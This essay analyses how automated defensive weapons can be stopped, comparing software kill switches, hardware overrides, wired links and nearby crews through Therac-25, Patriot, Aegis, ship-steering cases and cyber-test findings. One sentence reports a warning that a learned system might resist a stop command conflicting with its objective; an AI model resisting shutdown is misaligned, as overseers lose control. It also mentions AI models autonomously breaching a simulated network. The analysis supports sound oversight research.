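A no-fire zone protects only aircraft that the system has detected. If the radar misses a friendly helicopter, the program draws no zone around it and no alarm sounds, because the program detects no error. An identification check whose equipment has failed can also leave a friendly aircraft unprotected without raising an alarm.

The USS Gettysburg's identification equipment, which tracks friendly aircraft automatically, was malfunctioning before the ship fired on two American jets in December 2024. The Washington Times reports that a new watch had just taken over in the combat information centre and did not know about the fault. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew did not clearly understand which identification functions still worked, and that news of equipment failures was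 not reaching decision-makers. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed. People aboard, rather than software, decided to fire, but the incident shows how a safeguard can fail without anyone at the console noticing. Designers can make such a failure visible by having the weapon go back to requiring human approval for each shot whenever friendly-aircraft data stops arriving, but then a broken receiver slows down the defence.

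A safeguard can also fail because its specification, the statement of what the software has to do, is wrong. Hall distinguishes between verification, which tests whether a system meets its requirements, and validation, which tests whether it works as intended. A safeguard with a faulty requirement can therefore pass verification. In 2003 the Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile also fitted a British Tornado. Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the danger was evident before the war, but it was still there when the system went into combat.

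Software requirements sometimes leave out something that everybody knows. Scharre cites a retired general's account of the first deployment of F-22 fighters across the Pacific, when the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers knew about the date line but had not tested its effect on the software. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that flawed requirements, rather than coding errors, cause nearly all accidents involving software. She gives no count, but she had spent 30 years investigating such accidents and reading reports on them.

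Finally, a safeguard depends on the processor it runs on. If it shares a processor and memory with the program that aims and fires, a fault elsewhere in the software can deprive the safeguard of computing time or overwrite its list of no-fire zones. If the list is overwritten, the safeguard may still run on schedule but approve every shot.

### How far testing can go

In 2016 Scharre quoted an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The figures come from a programming handbook published in 2004, so they don't measure current practice, but they still help show why a program's size matters. The F-35 fighter had more than 20 million lines of code, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors even at the lower rates. NASA drove the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000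 lines, and large teams worked through them by hand. At the lower rates, a safeguard of 5,000 lines would have between zero and three errors, few enough for engineers to look for them one by one. These counts treat a misspelt label and a missing safety check as equal, so they don't measure how dangerous a program is.

Testing the finished weapon can show that mistakes are rare only if it covers a very large number of encounters. If a weapon attacks a friendly aircraft in a fraction p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n test encounters without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p encounters with no mistakes. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without an error.

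Scharre points out that Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft could have had millions of potential interactions in 2003. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 300 mistaken attacks over three million encounters. To be confident of no more than one mistaken attack on average over that many encounters, testers would need about nine million trials without an error. Only a simulator could run that many, and it would include only the situations its developers thought of and combinations of them.

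Machine learning weakens even this evidence, because engineers cannot read a learned program's rules to work out how it will handle cases they didn't test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers usually divide their data at random, train the program on one part and test it on the other. The test therefore has the same gaps as the training. If the data contains no friendly drones of a new type, even a perfect score doesn't show how the program will treat them. Accuracy can also decline during a war, because the enemy changes equipment and tactics while the program stays the same. The paper argues for regulation using invented scenarios and no experiments, but these two points follow directly from how developers build such programs. Colijn and Podar also warn that a learned system might resist a command to stop if stopping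 conflicts with its objective.

A safeguard that blocks only low-confidence targets may miss the program's mistakes, because the program can assign high confidence to a wrong identification. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that a neural network identified as particular objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

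### The Therac-25

The best documented case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. Leveson and Turner reconstructed its history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine had two treatment modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the patient's skin. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed most of them. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. A third position held a mirror that let the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam was never supposed to come on there. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position,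 the patient would receive an enormous dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. A single programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing code from the older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. The company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion but did not justify the figure.

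Eleven hospitals installed the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses, killing three of them. A normal single treatment is around 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm | Unknown |
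| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer | Unknown; AECL suspected a switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, then death after five months | Missed edit |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Death after three weeks | Missed edit |
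| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from complications, in a patient with terminal cancer | Counter rolling over to zero |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made the software stop checking for changes early in that period. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

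The beam was so intense that it overloaded the machine's dose sensors, which gave a low reading. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation didn't explain. The software treated the fault as minor and only paused the treatment. The operator was used to these pauses, and a therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She was in a separate room and couldn't see or hear the patient, because neither the video nor the audio monitor was working.

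The fault behind the last accident was in a safeguard. While the machine was being set up, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a stored number. The program checked the turntable only when this number was not zero. The number occupied one byte, which can hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. In Yakima the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, with the mirror still in the beam's path. A watchdog timer would not have helped there or in Tyler, because the program never froze.

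After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the switch system on its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never established that a switch was to blame. AECL's engineers could not at first reproduce the later fault at a hospital in Tyler. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until he could type a correction to the treatment settings fast enough to trigger it. AECL then told its customers to remove the cursor key and tape over the contacts. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing one fault at a time does not make a machine like this safe, because there will always be another bug.

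The Therac-20 offers close to a controlled comparison with the Therac-25, because it had the same software error but kept its hardware protection. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers kept tripping whenever a new class of students started using it. The physicist Frank Borger traced the trouble to unusual sequences of edits and found the shared error. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was a nuisance and injured nobody. Leveson and Turner attribute the Therac-25 deaths to poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up early reports, as well as to the missing interlocks.

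Weapon designers have a better excuse than AECL had for avoiding automatic cutoffs, because needlessly shutting down a defensive weapon could let an attack through, while a needless shutdown of AECL's machine only delayed a patient's treatment. But they face the same temptation to save on hardware. Leveson wrote in 2017 that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software in weapons and other systems, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

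### Safeguards with their own sensor and processor

AECL's eventual repairs included two devices that did not rely on the main program. A new circuit measured each pulse and shut the beam off after a single pulse that was too strong. The old software had waited for three high readings, which took 300 milliseconds. A separate sensor showed operators the turntable's actual position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six accidents. AECL did not complete all the changes until more than two years after the accidents in Tyler. An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes it had already planned would have prevented the last overdose.

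The equivalent on a defensive gun could be a small processor with its own power supply, its own barrel-direction sensor and a relay in the firing circuit. It would count rounds, time each burst and compare the barrel's direction with the no-fire zones. It could block the firing current but not trigger a shot, so the gun would fire only if both processors allowed it. Like a factory's safety controller, it would keep working if the main computer crashed, but it would still depend on its own code, which would be short enough to inspect thoroughly. The two programs would also need separate specifications to avoid a common-cause failure, because programmers who work from the same faulty document are likely to build in the same mistake.

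Such a device is best at checking simple physical quantities, as AECL's two additions did. Deciding whether an aircraft is friendly is much harder. If the device gets aircraft positions from the main radar, it is subject to the radar's errors, and if it has its own radar, it is no longer small or cheap. Aircraft could broadcast their positions to it, but crews in a war zone often switch such broadcasts off to avoid being found. An independent safeguard can therefore reliably stop a gun from firing too long or in a forbidden direction, but to stop it from firing at the wrong aircraft, the safeguard will usually still depend on information it shares with the main system.

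Technicians also have to maintain and test the device, and whenever the crew changes a no-fire zone, they have to update both processors. The gun won't fire if the processors' outputs differ during an attack, perhaps because a sensor worth a few dollars has failed. Crews would want a way to bypass the device in that case. The bypass would have to be a physical control, such as a key, because if the main program could set it, a single fault could both remove the safeguard and fire the gun.

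## Why an operator beside the weapon can stop it when software cannot

Scharre argues for keeping a crew beside an automated defensive weapon because he worries that a single cause could both make the weapon fire and remove the means of stopping it. He and Horowitz made this argument in one sentence in February 2015, and he expanded on it two months later in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He explained that a software "kill switch" works only if the communications link still functions and the weapon still responds to software commands. He contrasted this with the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, whose crews had physical access and could disable the batteries.

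In his 2016 report, Scharre identified two benefits of placing the crew beside the weapon. They are connected to it by cable rather than radio, and they can disable it by hand if it fails. A remote supervisor can intervene only through software. Scharre feared a "common mode failure" (also called a common-cause failure), such as a hack that both makes the weapon fire at the wrong targets and prevents people from retaking control.

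Automation makes such a hack easier to exploit. Scharre pointed out in Defense One that someone who hijacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to replicate the pilot's controls to fly it, while someone who gets into an autonomous weapon only has to alter its instructions, which the weapon then carries out itself. On a defensive gun, the alteration could be as small as a new speed limit.

Scharre argues that a crew limits the damage from a failure, because a weapon that nobody can stop may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. He does not argue that a crew makes failures rarer.

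In their original sentence, Scharre and Horowitz skip a step between co-location and a hardware override. An operator on the same base isn't necessarily within reach of the weapon, and even one who is can't do much without something to turn, pull or cut.

### The common-cause calculation

A little arithmetic shows why the argument is still strong. Suppose a weapon is firing wrongly and somebody tries to stop it. Let c be the chance that whatever caused the wrongful fire has also disabled the software stop. Let q be the chance that the software stop fails for some unrelated reason, such as a broken button, when the common cause has spared it. The software stop then fails with probability

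c + (1 − c)q.

Let h be the chance that the physical override fails. If it fails independently of the software stop, the chance that both fail is

[c + (1 − c)q] × h.

Armed forces have not published values for these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. With c = 0.3 and q = 0.01, the software stop fails 30.7 percent of the time. Adding an override with h = 0.05 reduces this to about 1.5 percent. The override fails five times as often as the software stop does for ordinary reasons, and it helps this much only because its failures have different causes.

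Now suppose that the switch sends a signal to the computer that controls the weapon. Anything that disables the computer then disables both the software stop and the switch, so the switch helps only when the software stop fails for some other reason. The chance of failure becomes c + (1 − c)qh, or 30.04 percent, which is less than one percentage point lower than with the software stop alone.

Real overrides may fall between these extremes. For example, an attacker might be able to restore the firing voltage through a maintenance connection that the designers forgot. If s is the chance that a cause that has disabled the software stop also defeats the override, the chance of failure is c[s + (1 − s)h] + (1 − c)qh.

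| Means of stopping the weapon | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Software stop alone | 30.7% |
| Two software stops on the same computer | 30.0% |
| Software stop and a switch that the same computer reads | 30.0% |
| Software stop and an override with a one-in-ten shared weakness (s = 0.1) | 4.4% |
| Software stop and a fully independent override | 1.5% |

A one-in-ten chance of a shared weakness nearly triples the failure rate. Even if the designers improved the override until h was 0.01, the rate with that weakness would still be 3.3 percent, about twice that of the cruder but independent switch. A designer with a limited budget should therefore look for hidden connections between the override and the computer before buying a better switch.

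The value of c depends heavily on what has gone wrong. With a design error, the stop command usually still works, so c might be 0.01. The software stop then fails only 2 percent of the time, and the override adds little. If a competent attacker has taken over the weapon's computer, c might be 0.9. The software stop would then fail 90 percent of the time, and the override would reduce this to 4.5 percent. The case for a hardware override therefore rests mostly on the risk of cyber attack. The 2003 shootdowns lend it little support, since Scharre does not suggest that the Patriots' software had stopped responding to commands.

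### Wired and radio links

The cable and the override protect against different things, although Scharre presents them together. An enemy can jam a radio link from many kilometres away, but to interfere with a cable, someone generally has to reach it or equipment connected to it. In the calculation, a cable mainly lowers q. If jamming raises q to 0.2 for a supervisor who relies on radio, the software stop fails 44 percent of the time. Replacing the radio with a cable brings this back to about 31 percent, but no lower, because the command still goes to the same software.

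Patriot has used both radio and fibre-optic links. A U.S. Army manual from 1987 describes a control shelter that commands its launchers by VHF radio. A later Army manual gives the choice of fibre-optic cable or VHF. The U.S. Air Force's *Patriot Battery*, a photograph taken in South Korea, shows a sergeant plugging a fibre-optic cable into a launcher. The cable lets the battery reach that launcher without radio, but the crew is still just as far away from it.

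A wired weapon can still depend on radio further up the chain of command. U.S. Air Forces Central describes a microwave system that connects Patriot batteries across the region with launch control, bouncing signals off the lower atmosphere to reach beyond the horizon. If staff at a distant headquarters were the first to realise that a battery was about to fire on friendly aircraft, their warning might have to travel over a link like this.

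Scharre considered deliberately cutting a weapon's communications so that nobody could hack it, but he thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefit. Malware can still get in when technicians connect the weapon to other equipment for maintenance, and the owners would lose their own means of retaking control.

How a cable can serve as a physical override depends on its material. A pair of copper wires can carry the current that holds a relay closed in the firing circuit. When the operator opens a switch, the relay opens and breaks the circuit without involving any software. Optical fibre carries light, so it needs a receiver at the weapon to turn the light into a current. The receiver can be a simple circuit that holds the relay closed as long as light arrives. If the light instead carries messages for a computer to interpret, the stop depends on software, even though a cable connects the operator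 to the launcher.

### Being near the weapon without being able to reach it

A Patriot crew works in a control shelter, away from the launchers. According to the 1987 U.S. Army manual, this shelter is the only part of the firing battery with people in it during an air battle, and it can control up to eight launchers. The later U.S. Army manual describes the launcher as "remotely operated" and self-contained, with its own power supply. Turning off the power in the shelter would therefore not turn off the launchers. The same manual lists the launcher's load as four of the older missiles or 16 PAC-3s, so eight launchers could hold 128 missiles with nobody beside them.

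The crew may not need to walk to the launchers, however. The launchers receive their orders from the shelter, so shutting down its computer or unplugging the data link should stop new orders from reaching them. People at the computer can do this even if the software does not respond to their commands. This is also a physical override, but earlier in the firing sequence. It works as long as no other station can give the orders and the launchers do not act on orders they have already received.

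Newer systems make the first of those conditions harder to meet. THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, has what the U.S. Army calls a "netted, distributed, and replicated" control architecture, so that the battle can continue without interruption. As with the backup computers on an Aegis ship, the system may keep working after a crew cuts power to its own station. Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3, is promoting a mast-mounted radio unit for communicating with the missiles in flight, as part of a network that connects dispersed sensors and launchers with an engagement centre. The network lets a battery defend a wider area, but it also spreads the weapon over more ground than one crew can reach, so a crew at a base that hosts part of the network is beside only part of the weapon.

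Distances are much shorter on an Aegis ship, but they matter less than the wiring. A sailor beside a missile hatch with no switch would be less able to stop the weapon than the officer with the Aegis key, who is farther away.

### Knowing that the weapon is wrong

The common-cause calculation assumed that somebody was trying to stop the weapon. If the crew doesn't realise that anything is wrong, nobody presses the software stop or turns the key, so both fail together. Let r be the chance that the crew recognises the failure while it can still do something about it. The weapon then goes unstopped with probability

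(1 − r) + r × (the chance that the means of stopping it fail).

With r = 0.5 and the earlier numbers, the weapon goes unstopped 65 percent of the time with a software stop alone and 51 percent of the time with an independent override as well. The override's benefit falls by half, from 29 percentage points to about 15. Even a perfect switch would add little to that, so the crew would gain more from a second radar or a better display.

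Scharre's own examples show how hard it can be for people very close to a failing machine to recognize what is wrong. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang, felt a jolt and could tell that the spacecraft was handling badly, but they and the ground controllers still took 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had some 2,000 alarms. A light that should have shown that a pressure-release valve was stuck open had failed, and the operators did not discover the open valve for two hours and 20 minutes. A weapon crew's task is easier in one respect, because the crew can stop the weapon without diagnosing the fault. But they have to see that it is shooting at the wrong target, which can look like the right one from inside a control room.

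A crew beside the weapon has some evidence that has not passed through the weapon's computer. This evidence helps most when a gun fires at an empty sky or swings towards its own ship, and hardly at all when the target is too far away to see. CNAS (2015) treated informed decisions and sufficient information as essential components of human control over weapons, but a crew with its hands on the switch can still lack both.

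Operators are less likely to recognize a fault under pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that operators defer to automation most in situations where its speed is most valuable, and that the technology is also most fragile in those situations. This applies to defensive weapons because during a mass attack, when the crew most needs automatic fire, most of the weapon's targets really are hostile, so the crew has good reason not to intervene.

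### Knowing how to stop it, and being allowed to

The USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer, had a working override on its bridge when it collided with a tanker in August 2017, but nobody used it. The destroyer was entering the Singapore Strait when its crew came to believe that they had lost steering. Control of the rudder had probably shifted by mistake from one bridge station to another, according to PassageMaker's report on the accident investigators' findings. The destroyer turned to port into the path of the tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

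Professional Mariner reports that steering passed back and forth between the bridge and a station at the stern over 26 seconds. The bridge crew regained the rudder less than a minute before the collision, too late to avoid it. Throughout, they had a large red button in front of them that would have returned steering to the main helm, but they thought it would send control to the stern. The investigators concluded that pressing it when the trouble began would probably have prevented the collision.

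The NTSB's summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, attributes the accident to poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The U.S. Navy found that no one on the bridge watch, including the captain and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the control console when steering fails. The button was for steering rather than weapons, and these accounts do not establish whether it worked through software, but the crew would have made the same mistake either way.

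People also tend to try the familiar control again before they use an emergency one. Marine Link reports a 2023 accident in which a ship's rudder swung hard to port after the crew transferred steering to the central helm. The chief officer pressed the same transfer button several more times. After about a minute the master used the emergency override, which worked at once, but the ship still hit a moored bulk carrier. A crew whose weapon does not respond to a stop command may well keep pressing the software button because it has always worked before.

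The Aegis key avoids much of this. In the simulated engagements in Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the tactical action officer turned the key back to red after each shot, so stopping the weapon in an emergency would take a movement the officer had already made many times. A crew might touch a breaker at the back of an equipment room only once a year. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment", while Aegis crews learned from using their system at sea every day. The McCain was also an Aegis destroyer, though, and steering it every day taught its crew only the controls they used daily.

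A lack of authority can be as much of an obstacle as a lack of training. Only the captain of an Aegis ship can activate the rules for automatic fire, unless the captain has delegated that power in writing to the tactical action officer. That restriction is sensible for starting the weapon but would be dangerous for stopping it, because the first person to see the mistake could be a junior sailor, who would have to persuade an officer while the weapon was still firing. Factories let anyone press an emergency stop. A navy has reason to be more careful, since a frightened sailor could disarm the ship during an attack, but it has to decide in advance who may turn the key to stop the weapon.

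### Many weapons with the same flaw

A software flaw exists in every weapon that runs the software, but a crew can usually stop only its own weapon. Scharre therefore urges armed forces to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. He sees human variety as a safeguard, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

Suppose an attack makes 60 weapons fire wrongly and disables all of their software stops. A distant headquarters with only a software stop could not stop any of them. If each weapon had its own crew and an override with h = 0.05, and every crew saw the problem, the crews would stop 57 weapons on average. Local crews can therefore limit a mass failure, but the chance that they would stop all 60 weapons is only about 5 percent.

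The calculation also assumes that the crews fail independently. On the McCain's bridge, a whole team had the same gap in its training. If 60 crews had learned from the same faulty manual, they could all misunderstand the same switch. A crew that found the flaw could help the others only by warning them, which again requires a working radio.

### Wiring, hardware and presence

An operator beside the weapon usually has a wired link to it and may also have a hardware stop. It is easy to credit the link, the stop or the operator's presence with what another of them does, but each can exist without the others.

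| Arrangement | Wired link | Hardware stop | Person at the weapon | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor abroad with a stop command sent by satellite | No | No | No | Jamming, or compromised software |
| Control post with a cable to the weapon's computer | Yes | No | No | Compromised software |
| Control post with a cable that holds the firing relay closed | Yes | Yes | No | A second path for the current, or a relay that sticks |
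| Soldier beside a vehicle with a wireless tablet | No | No | Yes | Jamming or compromised software, if the soldier can't reach the power |
| Sailor at a local panel that signals the gun's computer | Yes | No | Yes | Compromised software, if the sailor can't reach the power |
| Aegis key, as the former captain described it | Yes | Yes | On board, but not at the launcher | A stuck switch, or a wrong decision |

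The arrangement in the third row is the hardest to reconcile with the 2015 argument, because it has the full benefit of an independent override even though the operator could be in a bunker on the far side of the base. Keeping the operator close does make the break in the firing circuit cheaper to build and harder to interfere with, because the wire is short and stays inside the ship or the fence.

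The Pentagon's directive does not distinguish between these arrangements. It describes supervised weapons as "designed to allow operators to override operation" (quoted in Heller, 2023), which could apply to every row in the table, including the satellite link.

Human judgement does not require being beside the weapon either. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov made his decision at a console far from the satellites, and a remote supervisor could have reasoned in the same way.

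An operator beside the weapon can also improvise in ways its designers didn't plan. If the crew's key turns out only to send a signal to the software, they can still trip a breaker, pull out a cable or disconnect the ammunition feed, none of which can be done from a distant console. These measures are slow, however, and depend on someone knowing which cable to pull. Even people with full authority over a machine and every reason to stop it may need a long time to do so without a switch. In 2012, a new automated trading program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began buying high and selling low more than a thousand times a second. According to *Army of None*, the developers had not installed a kill switch. The firm's engineers took 45 minutes to halt the program, which by then had lost $460 million.

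## How a cyber attack can reach the weapon and its off switch

American weapons have many connections that an attacker could use, even though few connect directly to the internet, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The report, by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, rejects the view that this lack of direct connections makes weapons safer than other computer systems. Officials who run weapon programmes have often believed this. The report also lists powering a system on and off among the functions that can depend on software, and that an attacker could therefore compromise.

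### Ways into a weapon that is not on the internet

Engineers call a computer with no network connection "air gapped", but people still have to move data on and off it. Technicians plug in laptops and test sets to read fault records, and they load new programs from discs or USB drives. If any of that equipment has picked up malicious software elsewhere, it can infect a weapon that has never been online.

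If an attacker alters a software update at the factory, every copy of the weapon may accept it because it arrives through the approved channel. But refusing updates leaves known flaws in place, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

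Attackers can also reach a weapon through its suppliers. Many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. GAO gives the example of the 2013 theft of customer data from Target, an American retailer. The thieves entered Target's network through a refrigeration and air-conditioning subcontractor. From there they reached the payment system, which was on the same network but had no direct internet connection.

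Sensors and data links can let in false information or malicious code. An enemy who transmits towards a radar can create false echoes, which mislead the weapon without changing its program. A flaw in the software that decodes incoming messages is worse, because it may let a message alter the program itself. GAO lists radio and radar receivers among the possible ways in. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes trials on weaknesses in transponders, the radios that answer identification queries, and on military and civilian data links.

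Weapons and ships also contain small industrial computers that run equipment such as engines and fire suppression. Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices may not know which of these computers their weapons contain. Anyone who plans to stop a gun by cutting its power needs this information, because the breaker may have a remote control. A breaker that a computer can close again is a weaker override than one that moves only by hand.

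An attacker who gets into a minor component may be able to move on to an important one. In 2015, researchers hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component and from there reached the internal network that controlled the engine and brakes.

Finally, some attackers have physical access to the weapon. Pentagon testers call them "insiders" if they are authorised users and "near-siders" if they are not, such as visitors touring a Navy ship.

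| Route | Why the owner can't simply close it | Could it defeat a switch that breaks the firing circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance equipment | Technicians have to read faults and load data | Not through software alone |
| Updates | Old software has known flaws | Not through software alone |
| Suppliers | No armed force makes every part itself | Yes, if a supplier delivers a defective or altered switch |
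| Sensors and data links | The weapon needs to know what is coming | No, but false data may persuade the crew not to use the switch |
| Insiders and near-siders | Somebody has to operate and repair the weapon | Yes, by hand |

Closing one route does little if many others stay open. Suppose a weapon has ten routes, each with an independent 5 percent chance of letting an attacker in during a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Removing one route, such as an internet connection, lowers this only to 37 percent, while halving the risk on all ten lowers it to 22 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why an air gap is not enough to make a software stop trustworthy.

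### What American testers found

GAO reviewed reports of cyber tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could have jeopardised its mission. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens, manipulate the system and watch how the operators responded. A third team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

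A crew will use an override only if it knows that something is wrong, so the operators' reactions matter as much as the break-ins. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. When another team rebooted a system, its operators didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system's alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In one test the operators did notice and tried to shut the testers out, but the testers easily got around these efforts.

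GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was an automated defensive weapon. The programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service, although one programme had corrected only one of the 20 found in an earlier test. Other limits of the tests suggest that the weapons were more vulnerable than the results showed. The testers mostly used basic or moderately advanced techniques, and they had days or weeks, while a determined enemy could take months or years. One team had only 41 hours. The tests generally left out industrial controllers, and none that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. In none of GAO's examples did testers take over a weapon's computer and then check whether a key or breaker still stopped it, which would be the best test of the case for physical overrides.

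The Pentagon began applying its cybersecurity policies to weapons in earnest around 2014. The policies promote "cyber resiliency", or keeping a weapon's essential functions running during an attack, partly through redundancy. This protects a ship's defences from an enemy trying to switch them off, but it can also make the weapon harder for the ship's own crew to switch off, as the backup computers on an Aegis ship do.

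In a follow-up review in March 2021, GAO found that some weapons contracts left out cybersecurity requirements or did not say how the government would verify that the contractor had met them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's June 2026 finding that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight of weapons testing. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

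In the year to September 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they are likely to face. Four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The pass rate was higher than in the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) passed, but the difference could be chance. If the underlying rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one year in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers bullets and blast as well as hacking.

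DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the same annual report, is more relevant to automated defensive weapons. It lists cyber attack among the top five challenges for the American network that includes Aegis, Patriot and THAAD. Testers have examined individual components, such as the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England, where in July 2025 they looked for weaknesses that an insider or near-sider could use. But nobody has rigorously tested the whole network against cyber attack in realistic conditions, partly because some components were unavailable or could not be tested as configured.

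A new Army air defence launcher has the same gap on a smaller scale. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* describes a platoon of four missile launchers linked to a radar and an operations centre. In a 2024 trial, the Army tested the launcher and its magazine against cyber attack but not the connected platoon, so DOT&E could not determine whether the weapon would survive such an attack. The Army still sent prototypes to South Korea the following fiscal year. The launcher takes its orders from the operations centre, so even if it resists hacking, it could carry out a false order from a hacked centre.

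All these tests relied on human experts, whose time is scarce, but that scarcity is becoming less of a limit. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened, simulated company network on their own. The target was not a weapon and had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

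### The German Patriots in Turkey

In July 2015 the German trade magazine *Behörden Spiegel* reported that hackers had broken into German Patriot batteries in Turkey, near the Syrian border, and that the batteries had carried out "unexplained" orders. The magazine did not establish what the orders were or who had sent them. The German defence ministry said it had no evidence of such an attack.

The report remains unconfirmed, though it is not absurd given what American testers had been doing to other weapons in the same years. Strange behaviour can also have causes other than hacking. Interference between Patriot radars, for example, probably produced the false missile track that led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003. Even if the report were true, we would learn little about overrides from it, because the magazine did not describe a launch that the crew had tried to stop.

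### Physical controls in attacks on industry

Attacks on industrial control systems provide better evidence because investigators have published detailed accounts of them. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The US government's response team for industrial control systems interviewed the companies' staff. Lee, Assante and Conway analysed the attack in 2016 for an American electricity industry body and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

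The attackers had stolen passwords months earlier. They used them to take over the companies' control software and open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens. They also corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. The same attack caused the outage and disabled the software remedy, which is a common-cause failure. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Two months later, they were still running with reduced automation.

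The Ukrainian case is the clearest evidence that hand-operated equipment can keep working after attackers have taken over the software that normally controls it. It supports physical overrides for weapons only indirectly, because the attackers had switched the power off and the staff switched it back on, which is more like reviving a disabled weapon than halting one that is firing at the wrong target. The staff also had hours to act, far longer than the seconds available to the crew of a malfunctioning gun. However, they had to travel to unstaffed substations to reach the breakers, whereas a crew on the same ship as its weapon would already be nearby.

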